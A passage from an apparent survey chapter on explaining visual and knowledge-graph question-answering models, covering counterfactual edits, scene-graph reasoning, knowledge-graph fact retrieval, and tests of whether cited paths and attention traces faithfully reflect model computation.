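Often several equally small edits would change the answer. Painting the bus either blue or green changes the answer "red", and deleting either "cough" or "fever" from a patient's notes might flip a diagnosis. Reporting only one edit makes it look like the only thing that mattered, and whoever chooses what to report can pick the more flattering one. Naming the alternative answer removes some of the ambiguity. In Goyal's bird experiments, the best cell to replace was the same 78% of the time when the second photo changed but the alternative species didn't, and 42% of the time when the alternative species changed. Showing several different counterfactuals is safer than showing the first one the search finds.

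Editing one input can also break its match with the other. Removing the bus leaves "What colour is the bus?" without a correct answer, so the model's response shows how it handles a faulty question. In *Counterfactual Tests*, people judged that the task still made sense in 86.1% of their assessments of edited pairs, so even filtered edits fairly often leave a question that doesn't fit. Inputs can also be mismatched when each is realistic by itself. For example, a model may have seen few training pairs that combine a clear chest X-ray with notes describing severe pneumonia. The set $\mathcal{R}$ in the definition contains pairs because a check on the image alone, such as a count of changed pixels, can't detect these mismatches.

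Finally, some effects appear only when both inputs change. If the X-ray and the notes are each enough for the model to predict pneumonia, editing only one won't change the prediction, and neither will blanking one of two overlapping inputs. The prediction would change only if both were edited.

Two changes can also cancel out. In the photo with a red bus and a blue car, asking about the car instead of the bus changes the answer from "red" to "blue", and painting the car red changes it back. The final answer matches the first one, although it now depends on a different object. Testing for such effects takes many more runs. With 50 possible edits to the photo and 20 to the question, trying each alone takes 70 runs, and trying every photo edit with every question edit takes another 1,000.

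## Explaining an answer through the objects and relations in an image

To answer "What is the man left of the bus holding?", a model should find the bus, then the man to its left, then the object in his hand. A heat map could mark all three but not the relations between them, and an edit to the image would test "left of" only if someone thought to move the man. A scene graph represents objects as nodes and relations such as "left of" and "holding" as edges, so an explanation can name both the objects and the relations the answer depends on.

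### How a photo becomes a scene graph

Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built the graphs in *Visual Genome* from short phrases. People drew boxes around regions of each photo and described each region, averaging 42 descriptions per photo. Each description becomes a small graph. "Yellow fire hydrant" supplies an object and an attribute, and "man jumping over fire hydrant" supplies two objects and a relation. Merging the small graphs produces one for the whole photo, in which the man jumps over a yellow fire hydrant.

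The average photo has 21 objects and 18 relations. Since 21 objects form 420 ordered pairs, the graph records a relation for at most about 4% of them. Objects with no edge between them may therefore still be related in ways nobody mentioned.

Hudson and Manning (2019) turned these graphs into *GQA*, a VQA dataset. They standardised the vocabulary, removed inaccurate relations and added positional information. They then generated 22 million questions about 113,000 images by traversing the graphs. Each question comes with the steps that answer it. For a question about the colour of the apple on the white table, the steps are to select the table, check that it is white, move to the apple on it and read off the apple's colour.

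A new photo has no annotations, so a network has to predict the graph. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *Learning by Abstraction*, use a detector that finds up to 50 objects and estimates the probability of each possible label and attribute. They then draw edges between objects that are close together, and a second network predicts the relation on each edge. Connecting only nearby objects excludes almost 6% of the annotated relations before the second network runs.

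Scene graphs are used in two ways to explain answers, and *A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2023) groups both under "graph explanation". Some methods use a graph to describe an answer the model has already given. Others give the model the graph as input, so that it has to reason over the graph, and only this second use can show how the model reached its answer.

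### Adding a graph after the answer

Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering Using Scene Graphs*, start with an ordinary attention-based VQA model, which receives the photo and the question but no graph. After it answers, their method compares its attention map with the Visual Genome annotations for the same photo. Each region description $D$, with its box $R$, gets the score

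$$\text{attention}(R) \times \text{LM}(D \mid QA) \times \frac{\sqrt{\text{length}(D)}}{\log \text{area}(R)}.$$

The first factor is the total attention inside the box. The second, from a language model, estimates how well the description fits the question and the answer. The rest of the score favours longer descriptions and smaller boxes. The method puts the words "The picture shows:" before the highest-scoring descriptions. When the VQA model answered "tennis" to "What is this game?", one of the top results was "a tennis player hitting a ball". If a graph has no region descriptions, the method joins related objects into a list. For a photo taken in an office, the list included a keyboard with keys, a bag on a desk and cables on the floor.

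Only the attention factor depends on how the VQA model processed the photo. Suppose one box holds 60% of the attention and its description has a language score of 0.2, while another holds 30% and its description scores 0.5. If the lengths and areas are equal, the products are 0.12 and 0.15, so the explanation describes the box with half as much attention. The language score also depends on the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the model had answered "badminton", the formula would have favoured descriptions that go with badminton.

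Ghosh and colleagues had four members of their research group rate explanations for about 220 questions, without knowing which method produced each one. The full method beat a version without the attention factor on 52% of questions, lost on 28% and tied on 20%. Attention therefore helped select relevant descriptions. But the raters judged relevance, which is a form of plausibility, and the descriptions came from human annotators. An explanation that mentions a red and silver racket therefore does not show that the VQA model detected a racket or its colours.

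Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, tested whether such explanations help people anticipate a model's mistakes. In each trial, a participant received a photo and a question, predicted whether the VQA model would answer correctly, and then saw the correct answer and the model's five most probable answers. There were six groups of 15 people:

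| Group | Explanation before the prediction | Trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | None | 4,124 |
| Spatial attention | Attention map | 1,826 |
| Active attention | Attention map, which participants could then redraw | 1,021 |
| Semantic | Boxes around objects, a scene graph and a sentence | 1,261 |
| Object attention | Attention map over whole objects | 1,435 |
| All | Every type of explanation | 846 |

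The semantic explanations used Visual Genome annotations. Alipour and colleagues kept the five boxes with the highest average attention, filtered the scene graph by the same weights and generated the sentence with Ghosh's method. The groups with explanations saw them in every other block of five trials.

All five of these groups predicted the model's correctness better than the control group. Alipour and colleagues found that the improvement was statistically significant only on trials where the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, against p = 0.061 where it was right). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the chi-squared test treats trials as independent, but each person in the control group completed about 275. The group that received every explanation did no better than the others. In interviews, some of its members said they had too much information or that the explanations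 contradicted each other.

Participants also rated how helpful the explanations were. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right and worse predictions when it was wrong, so people were most likely to miss an error when they found the explanation helpful. The study did not isolate the scene graph's contribution, because participants always received it with the boxes and the sentence.

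### Following relations from object to object

A model that reasons over a scene graph can answer the question about the man and the bus in steps. Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1 and move the weight along relations with

$$\mathbf{a}' = \text{norm}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{a}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ holds the current weights, and $W_{ij}$ measures how well the relation from object $i$ to object $j$ matches the current step of the question. Each object $j$ receives the weight of every object $i$ that leads to it, multiplied by $W_{ij}$. The norm step rescales the result if any weight exceeds 1.

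Suppose a man in red stands to the left of the bus with an umbrella, a man in grey stands in front of it with a phone, and a bicycle leans against a wall on the left. The model first finds the bus and gives it a weight of 1. It then follows "left of", keeps only the men by taking the smaller of each object's weight and its match with "man", and follows "holding":

| Step | Man in red | Man in grey | Bicycle | Umbrella | Phone |
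| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow "left of" from the bus | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only men | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow "holding" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The umbrella's weight is the man in red's weight times the weight of his "holding" relation, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The phone's weight is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the model answers "umbrella". The explanation is the path from the bus to the man in red to the umbrella.

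Now suppose the network that predicts the graph places the man in red behind the bus, and his "left of" weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The umbrella then gets 0.09 and the phone still has 0.24, so the model answers "phone". The explanation is now that the man left of the bus is holding a phone. It is as clear as before and correctly reports how the model reasoned over the graph, but it is false about the photo. The path also doesn't explain why the network got the relation wrong. Drawing boxes around the bus and the chosen man would help a reader catch the mistake. If the man in grey had been holding an umbrella too, the answer would have been right by luck, and few people would have checked the path.

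Hudson and Manning's model, the Neural State Machine, moves weight in a similar way but learns the steps from questions and answers alone. It turns the question into a series of instruction vectors, and at each step it estimates how far the instruction concerns a relation, as opposed to an object or an attribute. If that share is $r$, the new weights are

$$p_{i+1} = r\,p^{\text{rel}}_{i+1} + (1-r)\,p^{\text{prop}}_{i+1}.$$

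The first term moves weight along matching relations, and the second gives weight to objects whose own properties match. If $r$ is 0.9 and the man in red gets 0.8 from the relations and 0.3 from his properties, his new weight is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

After the last of eight steps, a classifier receives a summary of the weighted objects and a vector for the whole question. The question can therefore influence the answer without passing through the graph, which matters because a model given only the question scored 41% on GQA. Hudson and Manning also trained a version of their model without relation labels, and accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 58.8%. The full model may still use the relations it displays, but many GQA questions evidently don't require them.

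*Graphhopper* (Koner, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to walk through the scene graph one edge at a time. The agent starts at an artificial hub connected to every node and gets a reward of 1 if it finishes on the correct answer and 0 otherwise. When asked for the appliance that isn't small, it moved from the hub to "large" and then to the refrigerator.

In another of their examples, the question was whether the pepper and the vegetable to the right of the ice cube were both green. The agent went from "green" to the pepper, returned to the hub, went from "green" to the vegetable and answered "yes". The answer was correct, but the path never visited the ice cube, so it doesn't show whether or how the agent worked out which vegetable was meant. The reward depends only on the final node, so training doesn't require the agent to visit all the evidence. Graphhopper also uses message passing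 before the walk begins, so the vegetable's vector may already have contained information about the ice cube.

### Selecting a subgraph

A model can also select a few nodes, rather than a path, and discard the rest before it answers. In *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, Tilli and Vu (2024) compare ways of training such a model, building on their earlier system. The model scores each node by how well the node's vector matches the question and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring nodes. It masks the other nodes and their edges, and the subgraph that remains is the explanation.

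Training is difficult because selection is all-or-nothing. A small change in a node's score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so an ordinary gradient gives no guidance. One solution, implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), makes the selection twice:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\text{top}_k(\theta + \epsilon) - \text{top}_k(\theta' + \epsilon)\right], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \lambda\nabla_z L.$$

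Here $\theta$ holds the scores, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\theta'$ holds scores adjusted in the direction that should reduce the error $L$. The gradient $\nabla_z L$ measures how the error would respond to including each node, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the scores are 2.0 for the bus, 1.5 for the man, 1.2 for the bicycle and 1.0 for the umbrella. The model selects the first three and omits the umbrella. If including the umbrella would reduce the error, the adjustment might raise its score to 1.5, and it would replace the bicycle. Training then uses the difference between the two selections to lower the bicycle's score and raise the umbrella's.

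AIMLE, a version of IMLE that adjusts $\lambda$ during training, reached an average accuracy of 93.3% on GQA with human-annotated graphs. The same model without subgraph selection reached 92.1%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so selecting a subgraph did not measurably reduce accuracy. Plain IMLE averaged 81.1%, and a third method, SIMPLE, averaged 91.1%.

Tilli and Vu also measured how often the answer and the words of the question appeared in the subgraph, and asked 60 people to choose between subgraphs from different methods. People preferred AIMLE's, as both measures predicted, but 44% of the 1,080 comparisons were ties. They conclude that the measures correlate strongly with human preferences, but they compared only three methods, and two random rankings of three items agree one time in six. Matching words and people's preferences are also evidence of plausibility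 rather than faithfulness. The masking is a better argument for faithfulness, because it prevents discarded nodes from contributing to the answer once the model has made its selection.

A subgraph still shows only which objects the model could use. It might contain the bus, both men and the umbrella without showing which man the model selected. Its size is also fixed, as Tilli and Vu acknowledge. With $k$ set to 3, the subgraph includes two unnecessary nodes when the question is about the colour of the bus, and omits two necessary ones when the answer depends on five objects.

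### Accuracy with annotated and predicted graphs

Models that reason over annotated graphs can outscore people, who get 89.3% on GQA. But GQA's questions were generated from those graphs, so the models receive the source of the correct answers, while people work from the photo. Accuracy with predicted graphs better indicates how such a model would do on a new photo.

| Model and data | Accuracy with annotated graphs (%) | Accuracy with predicted graphs (%) |
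| --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues, CLEVR | 100 | 97.9 |
| Shi and colleagues, CLEVR with swapped colours | 100 | 72.2 |
| Graphhopper, GQA | 92.3 | 56.7 |
| Neural State Machine, GQA | Not reported | 63.2 |
| Tilli and Vu with AIMLE, GQA | 93.3 | Not reported |

CLEVR contains computer-generated images of simple, easily detected shapes. In the version with swapped colours, the cubes in the training images have one set of colours and the cylinders another, and the test images swap them. Shi and colleagues found that, with predicted graphs, their model often told cubes from cylinders by colour and failed to recognise a purple cube as a cube. A path through that graph would include the wrong shape as if it were a fact about the image. With the true labels, the same reasoning method made no mistakes.

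On GQA, Graphhopper scored 81.4% when given annotated objects and attributes but predicted relations. Errors in the relations therefore lowered the score by about 11 points, and errors in the objects and attributes lowered it by about another 25. These figures are approximate because Koner and colleagues used a reduced version of the dataset for predicted graphs. Checking a path should start with whether each object is labeled correctly, since object and attribute errors lowered the score most.

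Koner and colleagues also report that Graphhopper far outperformed the Neural State Machine, but they tested a re-implementation because the original code wasn't public. The re-implementation scored 35.3% with predicted graphs and 34.5% with annotated ones, less than a question-only model. It probably didn't work properly, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original model, which scored 63.2%.

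Better graph prediction might not be enough to produce correct answers. In *Scene Graph Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2020), the method correctly answered only 53.2% of the open questions whose answer was in the predicted graph.

### Evidence that the graph leaves out

A scene graph can contain only what its vocabulary allows. The Neural State Machine has labels for 785 kinds of object, 303 attributes and 170 relations. If a man in the image is holding something that isn't among the 785, the graph must omit it or mislabel it, and the explanation will do the same. Graphhopper's reduced vocabulary and predicted graphs covered 77% of the items that served as answers in the training questions. Correct labels don't always help. *An Empirical Study on Leveraging Scene Graphs for Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that predicted graphs improved accuracy, but describes the difficulty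 of connecting a general word such as "equipment" with specific objects such as a laptop.

A scene graph records objects, attributes and relations, so it can miss other evidence for an answer. The survey *Visual question answering* found that many answers to Visual Genome's "when", "why" and "how" questions did not appear in the corresponding scene graphs. For example, the quality of the light might show that a photo was taken at dusk, but no node represents it. Testing on GQA doesn't reveal this limitation because its questions come from scene graphs.

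When a scene graph omits evidence, one remedy is to give the model other information about the image as well. In *Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering*, Damodaran, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2021) built late-fusion models that learn from several representations of an image. The other representations may supply the missing evidence, but a path through the graph then explains only one part of the model, and the answer may have come from another part.

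### Scene graphs as training data for vision-language models

A VLM can also learn to write out the steps of a scene-graph path without reasoning over a graph. *Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2025) builds training examples for this from GQA. The language model Llama 3.1 70B receives a question, the image's scene graph, GQA's list of steps and the correct answer, and fills in the result of each step. A VLM fine-tuned on these examples produces written steps and boxes around the relevant objects for new questions.

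A VLM that writes out its steps can name objects outside a fixed list, but those steps are less closely tied to its answer. In Shi's model, lowering the "left of" weight for the man in red necessarily reduces the weight that reaches the umbrella. A VLM could write that the man in red is left of the bus and still base its answer on the most prominent man in the photo. The training examples don't rule this out, because the language model that wrote them already had the correct answer and could have made the steps fit it. One check is to replace "the man in red" with "the man in grey" in the written steps, let the VLM continue from there, and see whether its answer changes from "umbrella" to "phone".

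## Explaining an answer through facts in a knowledge graph

A scene graph might correctly list a dog, a duck and a pond, but answering "Which animal in this photo is a mammal?" also requires knowing that dogs are mammals, which isn't visible in the photo. A knowledge graph stores facts like this as triples, such as (dog, is a, mammal), each linking two entities by a named relation. A system that looks up the fact can show it to the user along with the answer.

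### Looking up a fact

A system that explains its answers through a knowledge graph first links the objects in the photo and the words of the question to entities in the graph. It then retrieves the facts connected to those entities, scores them against the question and takes its answer from the best one. It also displays the fact, or chain of facts, that it used. In *FVQA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016) built an early system of this kind and a dataset for testing it. Volunteers chose something visible in a photo, picked a fact about it from a list, and wrote a question that required both. Each of the 5,826 questions therefore has an annotated supporting fact, and the answer is always one of the two entities in that fact.

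One photo shows a dog and a cat, and the question is "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?" Detectors find the two animals. A small network then assigns the question to one of 32 query types, which fixes the relation to look up (here "capable of") and whether the answer is in the photo or only in the graph. The system retrieves what dogs and cats are capable of, including playing frisbee, chasing rats and climbing trees, and gives each fact the score

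$$s = \frac{|W_Y \cap W_Q|}{|W_Y \cup W_Q|}.$$

$W_Q$ is the set of keywords in the question, and $W_Y$ is the set of words in the entity at the far end of the fact. In their basic forms, "climbing trees" and the keywords "climb trees" match exactly, so this fact scores 1 and the other two score 0. The answer is "cat", and the explanation is (cat, capable of, climbing trees).

The system answered 56.9% of questions correctly, compared with 43.1% for the best ordinary VQA network and 78.0% for people who could look things up. But it found the annotated fact for only 41% of questions, so for at least 16% of them it reached the right answer through a different fact. Some of those facts may have been just as good, but others could give the right answer by luck, as (cat, capable of, chasing rats) would here. That explanation would still be faithful, because the system did take "cat" from that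 fact, but a user would see that chasing rats has nothing to do with climbing trees.

The first step, entity linking, can also go wrong. *KVQA*, a dataset described in *A survey on VQA_Datasets and Approaches* (2021), has 183,007 questions about roughly 18,000 people, and a system has to link each face to the right entry in the knowledge graph Wikidata. If it picks the wrong person, every fact in the explanation may be true of that person but irrelevant to the photo. Scoring facts by the words they share with the question is another weak point. *Straight to the Facts* (2018) instead learns vectors for facts and for question-image pairs, so it can match a fact that shares no words with the question.

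Each question in FVQA also has exactly one supporting fact in a graph of roughly 194,500 facts, according to *Seeing is Knowing! Fact-based Visual Question Answering using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020). Questions from real users may need facts that the graph doesn't contain.

### Mixing facts with learned knowledge

Marino, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *KRISP*, worked with OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge but have no annotated facts. One part of their model is a transformer, initialised from the language model BERT, which processes the photo and the question and can draw on knowledge from its training. The other part is a GNN that passes messages over a knowledge graph of about 8,000 entities and 36,000 facts. Each part scores the possible answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score from either:

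$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \, \max\left(y_a^{\text{implicit}},\; y_a^{\text{symbolic}}\right).$$

If the transformer gives "electricity" 0.5 and "gas" 0.4, and the GNN gives "gas" 0.7, the model answers "gas". The winning score came from the GNN 47% of the time. However, the GNN also receives the transformer's summary of the photo and question, so a winning GNN score doesn't mean that the answer came from the facts.

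Marino and colleagues checked whether the facts helped overall. The full model scored 32.3%, the transformer without a graph scored 29.3%, and a version with the same entities but random links between them scored 30.2%. About two of the three points gained therefore came from the facts, and the rest came from having a larger network.

This doesn't identify the facts behind any single answer. The published figure shows individual examples with the facts that "seemed most relevant" to the question, photo or answers. For example, when the model answered that gas was heating a pot, the figure included the fact that gas is used for heat. Deleting that fact and checking whether the score for "gas" fell would show whether it mattered.

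*The Current and Future Role of Visual Question Answering in eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Caro-Martínez, Wijekoon and colleagues, concludes that VQA methods that use external knowledge can provide explainability, partly because the knowledge graph itself can serve as the explanation. This reason applies much better to the FVQA system, which takes its answer from one fact, than to KRISP.

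Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) argue more broadly in *Semantics of the Black-Box* that knowledge graphs can make neural networks more interpretable. A network trained on text learns statistical patterns among words, and its internal vectors may not correspond to any concept that a doctor or teacher uses. They propose to "infuse" the missing concepts from a graph. Shallow infusion adds them at the start, for example through the word vectors. Deep infusion uses the graph at every layer. One version measures how far the concepts in a hidden layer are from those in the relevant part of the graph, then corrects the layer accordingly.

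In one example, a student gets a question about projectile motion wrong, and the system traces the weakness to quadratic equations, a topic from an earlier grade. This is easier for a teacher to act on than a list of influential input features. But the curriculum graph links the two topics regardless of what the network computed. Although the graph provides suitable terms for an explanation, a separate test is needed to show that the prediction depended on them.

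### Attention over the graph as reasoning

The most direct tests are of models that combine a language model with a knowledge graph to answer text-only questions. A leading example is *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which answers multiple-choice questions by scoring each choice separately.

For each choice, QA-GNN links the words of the question and the choice to entities in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and retrieves the entities on short paths between them. The language model RoBERTa rates each entity by how probable its name is, given the question and the choice, and QA-GNN keeps the top 200. It then adds a "context node" that stands for the question and choice as a whole, and connects it to the entities they mention. Five rounds of message passing follow, each of which updates the vector $h_t$ of every node $t$:

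$$h_t^{\text{new}} = h_t + F\Big(\sum_{s} w_{s \to t}\, m_{s \to t}\Big).$$

The sum covers $t$ itself and its neighbours, $m_{s \to t}$ is the message from node $s$, which depends on the relation between the two nodes, and $F$ is a small network. The attention weight $w_{s \to t}$ scales the message, and the weights on all the messages that leave a node add up to 1. The probability of choice $a$ is then

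$$p(a \mid q) \propto \exp\left(\text{MLP}(z^{\text{LM}}, z^{\text{GNN}}, g)\right),$$

where MLP is another small network, $z^{\text{LM}}$ is RoBERTa's vector for the text, $z^{\text{GNN}}$ is the context node's final vector and $g$ summarises the rest of the graph.

Yasunaga and colleagues explain an answer by following the largest attention weights outwards from the context node. In one example, the weights lead to "elevator" and "basement", from both to "building", and then to "office building", the model's answer. In another, "sea" and "ocean" connect "crab" in the question with "salt water" in the answer. Yasunaga and colleagues present these traces as the model's reasoning process.

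The path formed by the attention weights may not show why the model chose its answer. RoBERTa's vector enters the formula for the final score directly, so the model could choose "office building" from the text alone and still produce the same sensible path. The weights also leave out the size of the messages they multiply, and attention maps over photos have the same problem.

Yasunaga and colleagues' best evidence comes from questions with negation. Adding the graph raised accuracy on these questions from 54.2% to 58.8%, but only to 55.1% when the context node had no links to the graph. One question was what kind of thing a round brush is when it is not used for hair. The context node's final attention to "hair" was weak, and the model correctly answered "art supply". When "not" was removed, attention to "hair" became strong and the answer changed to "hair brush", as expected if the trace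 is faithful. But removing "not" also changes RoBERTa's vector, which could have changed the answer by itself. Altering only the attention weights while keeping the text fixed would show whether attention itself affects the answer.

### Altering the graph

If a model reasons over facts, scrambling those facts should make its answers less accurate. Raman, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), using RN and MHGRN, two earlier models that also use attention over ConceptNet. They trained each model on the original graph, froze it, and then tested it on graphs with nearly every fact altered. They used four simple kinds of alteration and a fifth in which a learning algorithm chose new relations that made the facts implausible while keeping the model's answers accurate.

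| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN (%) | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN (%) | OpenBookQA, RN (%) | OpenBookQA, MHGRN (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model without a graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original graph | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between facts | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Facts rewired to unrelated entities | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
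| All but ten facts deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by the learned method | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, none of the alterations made much difference. Even with only ten facts left in the whole graph, both models were well above the accuracy of the version without a graph. Raman and colleagues also replaced the graph's entire contribution with a vector of zeros, and accuracy was still 64.8% for RN and 66.4% for MHGRN. More than half of the graph's apparent benefit remained when the models received nothing from it. Training with a graph had probably changed how the models processed the text, and a path of attention weights can't explain that kind of benefit.

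On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple alterations eliminated the gain from the graph, so the models did depend on its facts. Only the learned method preserved part of the gain, a little over half. The OpenBookQA results therefore give much stronger support to Raman and colleagues' conclusion that heavily altered graphs can maintain performance.

The learned method shows that a graph can make little sense to people and still help a model. For a question about someone who chose not to print cards, the method changed the path from "print" is the antonym of "handwritten" to "print" does not desire "handwritten". But the algorithm had searched for relations that kept the answers accurate, so its success doesn't mean that the models ignore relations. Replacing relations without regard to accuracy did hurt the models' performance on CommonsenseQA.

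Raman and colleagues then asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN gave the most attention on 30 questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the paths scored about 0.36 out of 1 for making sense. For relevance to the question and answer, they scored only 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly, but the scores suggest that neat examples such as the elevator and the office building are not typical of this kind of model.

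### Counting edges

A second challenge concerns how much reasoning the benchmarks require. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first pruned QA-GNN and two similar models, using a training penalty that favoured keeping as few weights as possible. All three models kept their accuracy, even though the layers that process the entities' initial vectors could be pruned almost entirely. Those vectors are what distinguish "elevator" from "basement" within the graph. The layer that encodes relations and node types was much harder to prune.

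They then built a replacement, the Graph Soft Counter, which gives each link a number between 0 and 1. The number depends only on the relation and on whether each end is the context node, a question entity, an answer entity or something else. Two layers then add the numbers up along the links. Suppose the link from a question entity to the context node is scored 0.2, the link from an answer entity to the context node 0.3, and a fact connecting the two entities 0.8. Counting links in one direction only, the first layer adds 0.8 to the question entity's score, and the second adds that score to the context node's total, which becomes 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.3. The total would be 0.5 without the connecting fact and 2.1 with two such facts. The model adds this total to a score from the text.

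The counter has about 3,000 learned parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module. It scored 74.5% on CommonsenseQA, against 73.4% for QA-GNN and 68.7% for RoBERTa alone. On OpenBookQA it scored 70.3%, against 67.8% for QA-GNN. A simpler version, which counts how often each type of link occurs and feeds the counts to a small network, scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA. The lead over QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it is safer to say that counting matched QA-GNN than that it did better.

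The counter also did best with only the entities that the question and answer mention. Adding other entities, such as the "sea" that connects "crab" with "salt water", didn't improve it. It can therefore reach this level of accuracy without bridging concepts like those that QA-GNN's traces show.

These results don't prove that QA-GNN itself works by counting. Two models can reach the same accuracy by different methods, so matching accuracy is evidence about what the benchmark requires rather than how QA-GNN works. The pruning result is more direct evidence about QA-GNN, but it comes from a version retrained to use fewer weights, which might have learned a simpler method than the original.

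QA-GNN's results on negation are the best available defence. If "used for hair" and "not used for hair" were linked to the same entities, the counter would give them the same graph score, so its text score would have to account for the negation. Comparing the two models on negated questions alone would be more informative than comparing their overall accuracy. In a pilot study, Yasunaga and colleagues also trained QA-GNN to carry out logical queries on a graph, some with negation and several steps. The right answer was among its top three 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a language model alone. QA-GNN can evidently learn to do more than a language model alone, but the pilot study doesn't show what it does on CommonsenseQA.

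For the counter, the list of links with their numbers is an explanation that is faithful almost by construction. It would show that "office building" was chosen because it had more links of certain types to the words in the question. Most people would probably find this less convincing than a path through "building", even though it describes the computation more accurately.

### Language models that cite paths

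In many newer systems, a large language model reads facts from the graph as text. *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) set out a common design. To answer which currency people use in the country where the Louvre is, the language model first proposes a chain of relations, such as "located in" followed by "currency". The system searches the graph for matching paths and finds Louvre → located in → France → currency → euro. The model then receives this path with the question and writes an answer. With a different prompt, it writes an explanation too.

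The path is easy to check because it is a real entry in the graph, but the explanation is still generated text. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026), for example, prompts the model to explain how the entities and relationships help answer the query. A model that has already learned that France uses the euro can describe the path accurately without having needed it to answer. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan in which removing the graph barely changed the accuracy of the answers' wording but removed all traceable evidence. The facts in the graph may also be wrong. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, describe how language models now extract entities and relations from documents to build such graphs, so a cited fact can be an error made by another model.

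Some studies check whether the cited facts support what the model wrote. *KG-TRACES* (2025) trains a model to label each claim in its reasoning as taken from the graph or inferred. Another language model, GPT6-Sol, judged the claims for 300 questions and found that the supplied paths supported 81.0% of those labelled as coming from the graph and 26.0% of those labelled as inferred, so the labels are informative but imperfect. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether correct answers relied on the retrieved facts, and the best models scored at least 0.9 out of 1. But a judge that reads only the text can't determine whether a model used the path or recalled the answer and then found a matching path.

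Another approach is to design the system so that the answer comes from the graph. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) scores an answer 1 if a query on the graph produced it directly, 0.5 if the query only narrowed down the candidates and the language model chose among them, and 0 if the model answered from memory. When the score is 1, the path did produce the answer, but this doesn't explain why the language model chose that query.

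Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, go further and make small language models walk through the graph, choosing one available link at a time. The model's answer is the place where it stops, so the path records exactly how it got there. They compare each path with the one the question implies, and find that the model with the most accurate answers doesn't always have the most accurate paths. As with the FVQA system, a faithful path can reach the right answer for a bad reason.

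### Testing whether the cited path mattered

If a model reads the path as text, one can test the explanation directly by changing the facts and asking the question again. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) kept the path that leads to the answer and replaced all the surrounding facts with unrelated ones. Across 125 questions and four models, accuracy (measured as F1) changed by only 0.003, which is what one would expect if the models relied on the answer path. The result was much the same for 48 questions that the models could not answer without the supplied facts, so recall from memory doesn't account for it. A score for the faithfulness of the evidence the models cited fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.888.

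Two other methods explain an answer by altering the retrieved facts one piece at a time. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes single entities, single links or whole sections of a path and records whether the answer changes. Its graph labels each entity with a category, such as disease or medication, so the method can also show which kinds of information the model relies on most. *XGRAG* (2026) removes or replaces entities and links, generates a new answer each time, and scores each piece by how much the answer's meaning changes. A language model may word its answer differently between runs, so repeating the question with the facts unchanged would be a useful control.

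These tests measure whether a fact caused the answer, which the language-model judges cannot do, but they can miss a fact that mattered. If two retrieved paths both lead to the euro, removing either one doesn't change the answer. The answer also stays the same if the model used the fact about France's currency the first time but answers from memory once that fact is removed. Replacing "euro" with "yen" in every retrieved path is a stricter test. If the model then answers "yen", the cited fact determined the answer. If it still answers "euro", it did not follow the graph, and the path it cited was probably not the reason for its original answer.

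## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Replacing "euro" with "yen" tests an explanation that cites a fact. Heat maps and highlighted words allow similar tests, because they imply that the output would change if certain parts of the input did. Kibria and colleagues found that researchers evaluate explanations of multimodal models largely without a system. A sensible minimum has four steps:

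1. Remove the parts that the explanation highlights and run the model again. If those parts were necessary, the score for the original answer should fall, and by more than it does after removing equally many random parts.
2. Keep only the highlighted parts and remove the rest. If they were sufficient, the score should stay close to its original value.
3. Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. An explanation of what the model learned should change.
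4. Make small, harmless changes to the input, such as brightening the photo slightly or using a synonym, and compute the explanation each time. If the output stays the same, the explanation should stay nearly the same.

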